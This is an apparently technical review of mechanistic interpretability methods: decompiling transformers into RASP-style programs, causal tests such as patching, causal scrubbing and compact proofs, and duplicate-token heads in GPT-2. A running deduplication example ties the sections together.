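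The 90% criterion also applies before the final simplification, which can lower the match. Replacing tables with library versions reduced the match from 92% to 80% in one program for the interleaved task and from 94% to 86% in one program for counting between numbers. Another model for the interleaved task gave a simpler program with a 97% match.

### What does a failure show?

Huang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that generalizing models tend to contain simple algorithms, while the others rely on more complicated mechanisms. This fits the length-generalization conjecture. In their view, a model that fails to decompile probably has no short program. But the method could also be too weak to find one that exists.

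The formal languages provide the best evidence of such misses. Of the five languages on which models generalized but did not decompile, four have C-RASP programs. One consists of strings without three 0s in a row, which a program can check by looking at the current letter and the two before it. The model for this language made no errors at any tested length, but its answers changed when Huang and colleagues linearized its layer normalization. For nested brackets, the models for depths 2, 4 and 12 decompiled into variants of one counting algorithm, but the model for depth 3 did not, although the task is essentially the same. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short algorithm when the linear approximation fails or when an MLP doesn't split.

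The fifth language is a version of the flip-flop task, which C-RASP can't express, so the failure there agrees with the theory. The model still scored 100% on inputs of up to 150 letters, but the test strings were not designed to be difficult.

The criterion also makes models that don't generalize harder to decompile. The program has to match their answers on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including long inputs they get wrong, and those errors may follow no simple rule. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. Three of them could then be decompiled. The other three still had a match of nearly zero after linearization, even though almost all their answers on those inputs were correct.

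Some of the undecompiled models seem complicated. When Huang and colleagues restored the original layer normalization and pruned again, most of these models still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match, so the linear approximation is less likely to have been the only obstacle. But a model could also keep many connections after pruning because it spreads one simple operation over many redundant components. A successful decompilation is therefore much more informative than a failed one. To measure how often the method misses a program, researchers could apply it to models whose programs they know.

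### Recovering programs from compiled weights

Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used it to generate a large set of programs and their weights, then trained another neural network to translate the weights back into code. More than 30% of the outputs were exact copies of the original program, and more than 70% did the same thing as the original.

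The translator learned only from compiled weights, which are much tidier than trained ones, so its success gives little reason to expect it to work on trained models.

### Training models that are readable from the start

Another option is to restrict a transformer during training so that it always corresponds to a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this with two constraints. First, each head reads only specific variables and writes its output to its own section of the residual stream, instead of adding it to what is already there. Second, each head's attention follows a table of 0s and 1s that pairs each query value with exactly one key value. If several positions match, the head attends to the closest one, and if none match, to BOS.

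Gradient descent can't directly adjust choices that must be either 0 or 1, so Friedman and colleagues train probabilities for each choice and sample from them with a method that lets gradients pass through. After training, they fix the choices and convert the model into Python code. On a small task, a model with two layers and one head per layer learned an induction head in this form. Other versions add MLPs and heads that work with numbers.

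The accuracy of these models varies widely by task. In *Reproduction Blog*, a student project at TU Delft, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues retrained them on five of the tasks from Weiss and colleagues and obtained these test accuracies in percent:

| Task | 8 letters, length 8 | 8 letters, length 16 | 16 letters, length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.74 | 62.84 | 42.06 |
| Histogram | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.93 |
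| Double histogram | 64.11 | 81.74 | 71.30 |
| Sort | 99.98 | 99.12 | 88.09 |
| Most-freq | 82.07 | 74.75 | 53.76 |

At the smallest size, most results agreed with those of Friedman and colleagues, who reported 98.40% for the double histogram and 75.69% for most-freq, the task closest to deduplication. The students kept the same number of layers and heads for the larger sizes, which may explain part of the decline.

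The reversal task shows that the difficulty lies in training. A two-layer program solves it at any length, but models trained from random weights on 16 letters and length 16 reached only about 24% accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention tables and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third 80.8%. When they left only the second layer's attention table random, accuracy fell to between 18.5% and 40.3%, so even one missing step was hard to learn with the others already in place.

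The resulting code is readable but long. The best most-freq program had 1,880 lines, or 666 after automatic clean-up. Line counts are a poor way to compare its complexity with that of a D-RASP program, because the Python code spells out its attention rules value by value, whereas a line of D-RASP can refer to a large table. For example, the sorting program above has five lines, but its attention table covers 150 numbers and so has more than 22,000 entries.

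*Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts readable programs from the Discrete Transformer, a specially designed architecture. Huang and colleagues note that both designs resemble D-RASP in keeping the results of different paths separate. But a program extracted from a restricted model describes only that model, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same task may have learned a different program.

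### Searching for a program without a transformer

One can also search for a program directly from examples, as *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does for C-RASP. The search changes one rule of a program at a time. It always accepts a change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that worsens it, which helps it escape dead ends. It generally accepts worse changes less often as the search goes on. Misclassified strings lower the score most, and long programs score lower than short ones.

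With 1,000 labelled strings per language, the search found programs for 13 of 18 languages that classified every example correctly, including examples not used in the search. Each search took about 90 seconds or less. On four languages that C-RASP can't express, accuracy stayed below 84% even on the examples used for the search. But accuracy also reached only 93% on the language of strings that contain at least one a, even though a program only has to check that the count of a's is at least 1. As with decompilation, a failed search doesn't prove that no short program exists.

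A program that gives correct answers on a finite set of strings may still fail on a longer one. Jiang and colleagues therefore translate their programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has automatic checkers. A checker can prove that two programs agree on inputs of every length, or return a string on which they differ. The search then adds that string to its examples and tries again. Starting from known programs, this procedure found equivalent ones for 15 of the 18 languages within the time limit. No checker can do this for every pair of programs, because the general problem is undecidable.

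This method doesn't examine a trained model, so even if the labels came from a transformer, the search could produce a program that matches the transformer's answers but might compute them differently. The proofs could be more useful combined with decompilation. Huang and colleagues show that D-RASP programs without position variables, with rounded values and certain limits on their tables, compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs. A researcher could therefore extract such a program from a model, translate it into C-RASP, and try to prove that it is correct at every length.

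### What a program for deduplication would look like

None of these projects has decompiled a model trained on deduplication. Huang and colleagues did not include it among their 11 algorithmic tasks or 17 languages, and none of the programs in their appendices performs it. Apart from most-freq, the closest case is run-length encoding, which turns "aaabcc" into "a3b1c2". Sochirca and colleagues trained a readable one-layer model on it and report an accuracy of 0.79, presumably 79%.

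D-RASP can express deduplication in about as many lines as copying. The following worked illustration writes out the two-layer next-letter rule, again with the input at positions 1 to 6 and the marker at position 7:

```
1. s1 = select(k=pos, op=(k is 7 or later))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=a1, k=token, op=-400*(k==q))
4. s3 = select(k=pos, op=(k is early))
5. a2 = aggregate(s=s2+s3, v=token)
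6. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Lines 1 and 2 correspond to the layer 1 head, and lines 3 to 5 to the layer 2 head. Line 6 is a special rule that turns BOS into the end token. If the inputs varied in length, the program would also have to locate the marker, perhaps by attending to it as the backward-copying model does.

The rank program would differ from the other program starting at the first line. Its first `select` would compare tokens with tokens to find repeats, and a later `select` would use the result as a key for counting. Successfully decompiling a model could therefore show which of the two algorithms it had learned, or that it had learned a third.

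The Bau Lab counting model would be a good first test because a person has already analysed it. By the same counting rules, its two layers of four heads would give a program of only about 150 lines before pruning. If Enouen's account is right, pruning should leave all eight heads. Most random inputs contain any given letter, so cutting the route for one letter should push the match well below 90%. It should also be hard to replace the tables with "same token" or other simple rules, since the model treats different letters differently.

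## How do researchers check that a model runs the claimed algorithm?

An extracted program can match a model's answers and still compute them differently, so researchers also test what happens inside the model. Suppose someone claims that a model removes duplicates by marking first occurrences, ranking them and retrieving letters by rank. The possible evidence, from weakest to strongest, would be:

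| Evidence | What a researcher does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Looks for repeated letters that attend to their earlier copies | The head may pass on nothing useful |
| Probe | Trains a simple model to read the marks from the residual stream | The transformer may not use the marks |
| Ablation | Removes the head that seems to write the marks | The head may matter for another reason |
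| Activation or path patching | Replaces one mark with a mark from another input | Several algorithms may predict the same change |
| Interchange interventions | Makes many such swaps in both the model and the program, and compares the results | Another program may agree just as often |
| Causal scrubbing | Replaces everything the claim treats as irrelevant | A vague claim passes easily |
| Proof | Derives a guaranteed accuracy from the weights | The guarantee covers the answers, and an algorithm only indirectly |

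### Attention maps can hide a lookup

A head's OV circuit decides what it copies, so a position can get most of the attention and add almost nothing, or get little and still supply the answer. A blog post from June 2026, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describes a model where this matters. The model reads a row of one-bit memory cells and must output the bit at a given address.

With a small memory, the attention maps clearly showed one layer gathering the address and the next attending sharply to the right cell. With a larger memory, attention barely concentrated on the right cell for most addresses. But the model still used that cell. Flipping its bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit did so about 0.5% of the time.

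The flip test shows which cell matters, but not how its bit reaches the output. To trace the route, the author ran the model on an original input and on a copy with the addressed bit flipped. The author then inserted the original residual stream into the second run, one layer and position at a time, and checked where this restored the original answer. The bit moved from its cell towards the output position over several layers. The data refuted two of the author's other expectations, that one layer would refine an earlier lookup and that the heads would divide the addresses among themselves.

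### Information a model holds but doesn't use

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how a successful probe can mislead. They trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ gives the digit's position, counted from 0 on the right. For 255 in base 16, positions 0 and 1 both hold the digit 15. The general formula is

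$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The models reached 99.83% accuracy on combinations of $N$ and $B$ that they had not seen in training. They may compute $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder. Probe results alone do not show that they use this algorithm, because some of the probed quantities were nearly as easy to read from networks with random, untrained weights. In the trained models, probes at the token that holds $D$ predicted $B^D$ perfectly and the quotient almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$, where 1 is perfect). A linear model given only $N$, $B$ and $D$ did much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient.

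Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions take from that token. They replaced the keys and values those positions read from it with ones from a second input, and left the token's residual stream unchanged. This is a form of path patching, which changes a value along one connection only. When the second input differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the models always kept their original answer. When it differed only in $D$, they switched to the second input's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so the connection carries $D$, not the quotient, even though a probe can read the quotient at the same token.

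The result doesn't rule out that the models compute a quotient somewhere else. Darade and Thorat looked for such a place by removing as many attention connections as they could. With only a fifth of the connections left, the models still reached 93.4% accuracy, and information about the three numbers mostly moved separately until it reached the output positions. The processing at those positions remains partly unexplained.

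A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* reports on six two-layer models that read pairs such as "Mara amber ; Ivo cedar" and must answer "cedar" when asked for Ivo. This requires identifying which pair matches the question. Probes for the matching pair did not reach the study's threshold in any run, but tests of causal use did in four of the six. The matching step seems to be spread over many directions, so no simple readout captures it.

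For deduplication, a probe would therefore not show whether the model uses first-occurrence marks to rank letters, whether or not it found them. The retrieval study's author also checked whether the tests were too easy to pass by applying the same measurements to a model that had memorized a short story. That model had 100% accuracy on training text and under 3% on test text, and the author found no convincing mechanism in it.

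### Choosing what to put in place of an activation

Ablation shows whether a model depends on a component by replacing the component's output, but the result can vary with the replacement value. Setting the output to zero may give later layers a value they never normally receive. In the attention-only version of the rank program, new letters have a mark of 1/2 and second copies 1/3, so a mark of 0 would be unlike anything the counting head normally receives. Using the component's average output stays closer to the usual range, but the average can still be a value that no real input produces.

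Gupta and colleagues could measure this problem because they had trained their models to follow known circuits. In one model, they ablated components outside the circuit one at a time. Ablating the median component changed 75% of the answers when they replaced its output with zeros, but none when they used averages. They note that their circuits may not be entirely accurate, but that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

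Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a run on another input, which avoids invented values. It can also test a proposed algorithm as well as show whether a component matters, because the algorithm predicts the model's new answer. An interchange intervention makes the corresponding swap in both the model and the algorithm, then compares their answers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the answers match.

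### A worked test on "b a b c a d"

To test the rank program, a researcher could swap the mark at position 3, where b is a repeat. The replacement should come from an input where the third letter is also b but is new, such as "e a b c a d". The researcher runs the model on that input, saves what the marking head writes at position 3, and inserts it at position 3 while the model reads "b a b c a d". All letters and positions stay the same. If the model marks first occurrences and counts them, the swap should have these effects:

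| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | b | c | a | d |
| Mark before the swap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mark after the swap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank before the swap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank after the swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Every rank from position 3 onward rises by one, and the answer changes from "b a c d" to "b a b c d". In the attention-only construction, the counting head's attention weight from position 6 to BOS should also fall from 1/5 to 1/6, so the researcher can check this intermediate step as well as the answer.

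Other algorithms predict different results:

| Algorithm | Ranks after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark, count, and retrieve ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on | 1 2 3 4 4 5 | b a b c d |
| Mark, count, and look up the rank of the letter just written | 1 2 3 4 4 5 | b a b a b a … |
| Count with one detector per letter, and use marks only for retrieval | 1 2 2 3 3 4 | Tie between a and b in second place, then c d |
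| Write the earliest letter not yet in the answer | No ranks | b a c d |

The second algorithm is the RASP-L version. After writing the extra b, it looks up where b first appeared, finds rank 1 there, and writes the letter with rank 2, which is a. It therefore never gets to c. In the third algorithm, the ranks don't depend on the marks, so a at position 2 and b at position 3 both count as first occurrences with rank 2.

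An unchanged answer would be weak evidence for the next-letter rule, since the swap might have missed the place where the model stores its marks. The researcher also needs a swap that should change the answer under that rule. The earlier test changed the written answer from "b a" to "b c". To make the same change inside the model, the researcher leaves "b a" in place and replaces only the output of the head that collects written letters with that head's output from a run on "b c". The next-letter rule still predicts a, and retrieval by rank still predicts c.

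Two more swaps would make the test of the marks more convincing. The first takes the mark from the third letter of "e b b c a d", which is also a repeat, so the answer should not change. If it does, the head's output contains more than a mark, perhaps the position of the earlier copy. The second takes the mark from the fourth letter of "c a b c a d", which is a repeat, and inserts it at position 4 of the original input. This should remove c and leave "b a d".

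The rank program uses each mark twice, first to count and then to exclude repeats from retrieval. Path patching can separate these uses. If the new mark at position 3 reaches only the counting head, the ranks rise but retrieval still excludes position 3, so no usable letter has rank 3. If the mark reaches only the retrieval head, the ranks stay the same, and "a" and "b" tie for rank 2. The program outputs "b a b c d" only if the mark reaches both heads.

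A high score over many random pairs can be misleading. With six random letters from an alphabet of 26, the third letter is new 92% of the time, so two random inputs have the same mark at position 3 in 86% of pairs. The program predicts that swapping the marks changes nothing in those pairs, so a model that ignored marks would still have an interchange intervention accuracy of 86%. Researchers should report accuracy separately for pairs with different marks, since that model would score 0% on them.

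### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

While swapping one value tests one part of a claim, causal scrubbing tests the whole claim at once. It replaces everything that shouldn't matter if the claim is right, in which case the model should predict as well as before.

The researchers who developed the method applied it to a two-layer attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The researchers measured the model's loss on text where induction was likely to help. When they ran only the two induction heads on a different, random text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They then scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered, scrubbing the inputs to the heads' queries, keys and values separately and then together:

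| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account of induction | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also run four first-layer heads without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replace three of those four with heads that attend only to the current token, and restrict the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

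In the standard account, queries and values come directly from token embeddings, and keys come from a previous-token head. Tested separately, each part of this account recovered at least half of the gap, but all three together recovered only 35%. This means that the model's induction heads use more information than the account includes, such as matches over more than one token, not that the model lacks induction heads. The researchers weren't surprised, and some of the people who first described induction heads had guessed roughly the right figures in advance.

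The last two rows show why the score alone isn't enough. The fourth hypothesis recovered the most but specified little about what the unrestricted heads do. A hypothesis in which every part of the model matters would recover 100% and explain nothing. The researchers therefore went on to the fifth, which recovered slightly less but was more specific.

To mark a repeat in deduplication, a head must attend to earlier copies of the token and write something that differs when a copy exists, such as the weight left on BOS. Three of the unrestricted heads often attended to all earlier copies of the current token, which looks like a search for duplicates on an attention map. But all copies of a token have the same embedding, so attending to several gives the same output as attending only to the current one. The induction heads' queries recovered almost as much when the three heads attended only to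 the current token.

To scrub a deduplication model, a researcher could go beyond the single swap and replace every mark at once, each with a mark of the same value from a different random input, then do the same for the ranks. A model that uses only marks and ranks would still give the right answers, but one with separate records for particular letters, like the one Enouen analysed, would probably fail because the replacement records would belong to the wrong letters.

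### Models with known answers

Researchers can test their methods on compiled Tracr models, whose algorithm they already know. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 RASP programs for this purpose, including one called "remove duplicates". They checked each program and its compiled transformer against a separate Python version on 1,000 inputs.

Unlike the rank program, the duplicate-removal program replaces every letter that occurs more than once with 0, including its first occurrence, so "b a b c a d" becomes "0 0 0 c 0 d". It has to count each letter, but it doesn't have to mark first occurrences or compute ranks. An interpretability method that passes a test on this program may therefore still fail on a program in which each step depends on the one before.

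Because compiled weights are so unlike trained ones, Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend these models for testing interpretability methods, but not for developing them.

The 86 transformers of Gupta and colleagues are closer to ordinary models, and 59 of them use programs from TracrBench. Training rewards each of these transformers for three things:

- It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- If a component has an assigned role in the program, swapping its activation changes the answer as the program predicts.
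- If a component has no assigned role, swapping its activation leaves the answer unchanged.

An earlier training method lacked the third condition. Models trained that way passed all the swaps on assigned components, but other components still influenced their answers. In the worked test, a deduplication model could likewise respond correctly to every swapped mark while other heads did part of the computation.

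Gupta and colleagues used these models to compare methods for circuit discovery, the automatic search for the connections that produce a behaviour. ACDC works backward from the output and removes connections that have little effect. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components or connections to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A variant of EAP averages gradients over several intermediate points.

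On 16 of the models, ACDC found the true connections significantly more reliably than subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison using hand-derived circuits found no clear difference. The averaged version of EAP did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

The benchmark itself may explain part of this ranking. Because the models had trained until they passed every swap, their gradients were very small, which puts gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The models are also tiny, and each runs only one algorithm. But circuits found by hand are also questionable as ground truth. In GPT-2 small, some components outside the accepted circuit for picking the unrepeated name had larger effects than some components inside it.

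Finding the right connections is only part of identifying an algorithm. A circuit-discovery method might show that a deduplication model needs one head in layer 1 and another in layer 2, but not whether the first head marks repeats or collects the letters already written.

### When several explanations pass

Even perfect results on these tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so they could search all its possible circuits.

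Researchers found 85 different circuits in one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, which assign a logical operation to every unit. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

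XOR is an extreme case because its two inputs allow only four combinations, which many different explanations can fit. Deduplication gives researchers many more cases and longer answers to compare. In the same study, fewer explanations fit networks that had to compute several logical functions at once, though the number of explanations stopped falling at about four functions. The worked test also shows that swaps can distinguish between specific rival algorithms, but such tests can't rule out that someone will think of another algorithm that fits.

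A second source of ambiguity is how a researcher locates a variable inside the model. The worked test swaps a head's whole output, but if several variables share the same activations, the researcher first needs a function that separates them, called an alignment map. Researchers can train this map to make the swaps succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can produce every possible answer.

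A swap can succeed even if the model doesn't run the claimed algorithm, because a complicated map between the activations and the algorithm's variables can do the calculation instead. At position 3 of "b a b c a d", the activations may contain enough information to identify the letters so far. The map could use them to calculate whether b is new, even if the model never does. It could then produce new activations that happen to lead to "b a b c d", the output the algorithm would give if that b were marked as new.

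Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on picking the unrepeated name in a sentence. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a complicated map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. They measured this on examples they had not used to train the map, so testing on held-out data alone doesn't prevent the problem. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

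For deduplication, a researcher should therefore keep the map simple, ideally swapping the output of a single head or one direction in the residual stream, and should run the same procedure on an untrained model. If the untrained model passes too, the result can't show what training produced. However, a simple map can miss information that a model stores in a complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated the map should be.

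Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets researchers predict and control a model may be good enough. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, check whether two models share an algorithm without first saying what it is, so they don't have to choose among explanations.

One method compares two models by making altered copies of each, changing only components that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own altered copy than to those of the other model. If the copy is closer only half the time, the two models are indistinguishable and score 1. If the copy is always closer, they score 0.

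Sun and Toneva tested this on a task related to finding duplicates: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list and two that count repeats, and made 100 models of each. Pairs of models with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting program and one counting program averaged only 0.01.

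The same comparison could help with deduplication. A researcher could build one set of models that follow the rank program and another that follow the next-letter rule, then see which set a trained model resembles. Low scores with both sets would suggest a third algorithm. However, the researcher must know in advance which components are irrelevant, and the method compares activations only up to a linear transformation. Errors in circuit discovery or in assumptions about how models store information could therefore affect the result.

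### Proving a model's accuracy

The tests described so far all use a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all its inputs. They trained 151 attention-only models, each with one layer and one head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

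In these models, increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The OV circuit then copies that number to the output. Position hardly matters, since setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero left accuracy practically unchanged.

The most direct proof runs the model on all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. Shorter proofs use the mechanism to skip most of the work:

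| Proof | Estimated number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Check pairs of numbers, with better error estimates | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Check pairs of numbers, with simpler error estimates | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

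The second proof works because attention computes a weighted average. Take an input with its largest number, its last number and two other numbers. If the model gives the right answer when either of the other two fills both places, it also gives the right answer when both are present. The proof therefore only has to cover three different numbers at a time. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

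To save more computation, the proof has to treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for each. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that gives the unexplained parts whatever values do the most harm. These assumptions can be too pessimistic. Suppose two error terms both depend on the last number in the input. If the proof takes the worst case of each term separately, it may use 5 as the last number for one term and 60 for the other, even though both terms come from the same input. The better estimates in the third proof reduce this problem by subtracting an average effect before finding the worst case.

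A good guarantee is better evidence that researchers have found the algorithm when the proof is short. Checking every input gives the best guarantee but requires no explanation of how the model works. A short proof relies on shortcuts that work only if the model behaves roughly as the proposed explanation describes. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for models whose attention scores depended less on anything other than the size of each number.

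For deduplication, checking every input is possible only for short sequences. There are about 309 million six-letter sequences from a 26-letter alphabet, but about $2 \times 10^{28}$ sequences of 20 letters. A model that treated all letters exactly alike would need far fewer checks, since a six-letter sequence has only 203 possible patterns of repetition. Trained models may not do this. In the Bau Lab counting model, different letters take different routes, so a proof would have to cover each route or bound the differences between them.

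Worst-case assumptions weaken the guarantee more as layers are added. Even in the one-layer models, approximating each matrix behind the attention scores separately gave error bounds so large that the guarantee was useless. The actual errors largely cancelled out, but Gross and colleagues had no short argument for why. In a deduplication model with two or three layers, errors in the marks would add to those in the ranks and retrieval.

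A later project, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), tries to generate such proofs automatically. It starts from a crosscoder, a network that learns to describe the activations of several layers as combinations of a few shared features. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. The errors came largely from features that interact within the same MLP unit. The project derives an explicit formula for these interactions only in MLP layers, so applying the method to an attention-only model would first require a similar formula for attention.

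## Do language models detect and count repeats in the same way?

Language models trained on ordinary text contain attention heads that detect repeated tokens. In one small attention-only model, such a head works much like the marking head with a BOS token. Researchers understand less about how these models count and have not yet traced a complete deduplication circuit in any of them.

### Duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small

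The best-known example is the name task that Adhikari later reduced to symbols. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small scores the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output using path patching, with replacement activations from sentences that contained three unrelated names. Three "name mover" heads in late layers attend from the last word to Mary and copy the name. Their queries depend on four heads that attend to the second John and reduce the name movers' attention to John. These four heads read the output of earlier heads at the second John. Two of those earlier heads, 0.1 and 3.0 (layer first, then head, both counted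 from 0), attend to the first John, so they were named duplicate-token heads.

Two induction heads also signal that the name is a repeat. At the second John, they attend to the word after the first John. A further search found one weaker duplicate-token head and two weaker induction heads. The model needs both groups. Within the circuit, the right name's logit is normally about 3.1 higher than the wrong name's. Replacing the outputs of the three duplicate-token heads with their averages reduced this gap to 0.6, and doing the same to the four induction heads reduced it to about 1.0.

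The signal indicates where the earlier copy is, as well as whether a token is a first occurrence. Wang and colleagues showed this by changing the outputs of the four steering heads. When they inserted outputs from sentences with unrelated names in the same positions, the right name's lead fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the names but swapped the positions of the first Mary and the first John, the lead became −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Adding words before the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the signal gives the distance between the copies. In "b a b", position 3 would then record that the earlier b is two positions back.

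The later heads use this signal to avoid both copies of John. That works for finding a name that occurs once, but deduplication has to keep the first copy. The same signal can also have the opposite effect. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) finds that when the model must give the colour of an object mentioned earlier, the repeated object name helps later heads choose which colour to copy.

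Wang and colleagues tested whether the model relies on repetition by adding a sentence that repeated Mary's name as well. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's. They did not examine the duplicate-token heads' weights to confirm how these heads match tokens. The circuit also depends on MLPs, since removing all of them after the first layer made the wrong name more likely than the correct one.

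### Heads that test for membership

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) asked whether such heads detect any repeated token, not only names. Balogh found candidate heads, mostly in early layers, in all four models studied: GPT-2 small, medium and large, and Pythia-160M. The three in GPT-2 small (heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11) all rank among that model's top four duplicate-token heads, so the study's main new contribution is measuring how they behave.

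Balogh compares them to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. The filter starts as a row of $m$ bits, all 0. Adding an item sets $k$ of them to 1, and hash functions determine which ones. To check an item, the filter looks at that item's $k$ bits and reports a match if all are 1. It never misses an item that someone has added, but it can report a false match if other items have set the same bits. After $n$ items, the false-positive rate is about

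$$p \approx \left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

A Bloom filter with 5 bits and one hash function would have a false-positive rate of 63% after 5 items and 98% after 20. Head 1.11 follows this kind of curve, with a fitted capacity of about 5 bits. The other two heads have false-positive rates of 0–4% even with 180 distinct tokens in the context, where a 64-bit filter with one hash function would reach 94%.

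Balogh chose 64 bits because each head has 64 dimensions, but the comparison is inexact because a Bloom filter stores all its items in one shared row of bits, while an attention head keeps a separate key for every position. The head's memory therefore grows with the input and doesn't necessarily fill up in the same way. The two precise heads seem closer to the marking head.

Their errors also depend on what the tokens mean. Balogh replaced the second copy of a word with another word whose embedding was more or less similar:

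| Head | False positives at cosine similarity 0.9 | Attention to repeats in Wikipedia text, relative to other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 54 times |
| 0.1 | 58% | 49 times |
| 1.11 | 85% | 23 times |

At a similarity of 0.4, all three rates were 1% or less. An exact deduplication program would therefore work better with letters, whose embeddings can be far apart, than with synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician".

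The paper corrects its initial finding that a fourth candidate, head 3.0, follows the Bloom filter curve. Controls showed that the head attends broadly to all earlier tokens and that the curve came from the length of the input. Head 3.0 is one of the two duplicate-token heads that Wang and colleagues first identified. They ranked it among the top three of the 144 heads for attention to repeats in random text, while Balogh ranks it 50th. The two tests used different inputs, and Balogh doesn't explain the conflict.

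Ablation gives only weak evidence of what the heads do. Balogh ablated all four candidate heads together and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Setting the heads' outputs to zero raised perplexity by 14% on sentences with repeats and left it almost unchanged on others. Replacing the outputs with their averages raised it by 9% on sentences with repeats and 13% on those without, so the heads seem to do more than detect repeats. Balogh describes the evidence for Bloom filters as behavioural because it comes from attention patterns, not an analysis of the QK weights.

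### Neurons that respond to distant repeats

Some neurons in GPT-2 small's first MLP use the output of duplicate-token heads in another way. Head 0.5 attends roughly evenly to all copies of the current token, including the current token itself. The copies have the same token embedding but different position embeddings, so the head in effect writes the token together with the average of the copies' positions.

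If a token occurs at positions 200 and 500, the average at position 500 is 350. This alone doesn't reveal a repeat, because a new token at position 350 gives the same average. But other heads attend mostly to the last few tokens and so provide the current position. When the neuron combines the two, the current position largely cancels out, leaving

$$\text{current position} - \text{average position of all copies}$$

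This value is 0 for a new token and positive for a repeat. Copies about 100 positions back on average raise neuron 1168's activation by about 1. The neuron tends to respond to words that recur once a paragraph and not to common words, whose copies are too close together.

An attention-only model could compute the same difference with two heads, one averaging the positions of all copies and the other attending to the current position. This difference would mark nearby repeats only weakly, because the second letter of "b b" would get a value of only one half. The analysis of these neurons also treats layer normalization as linear and doesn't trace how later layers use their outputs.

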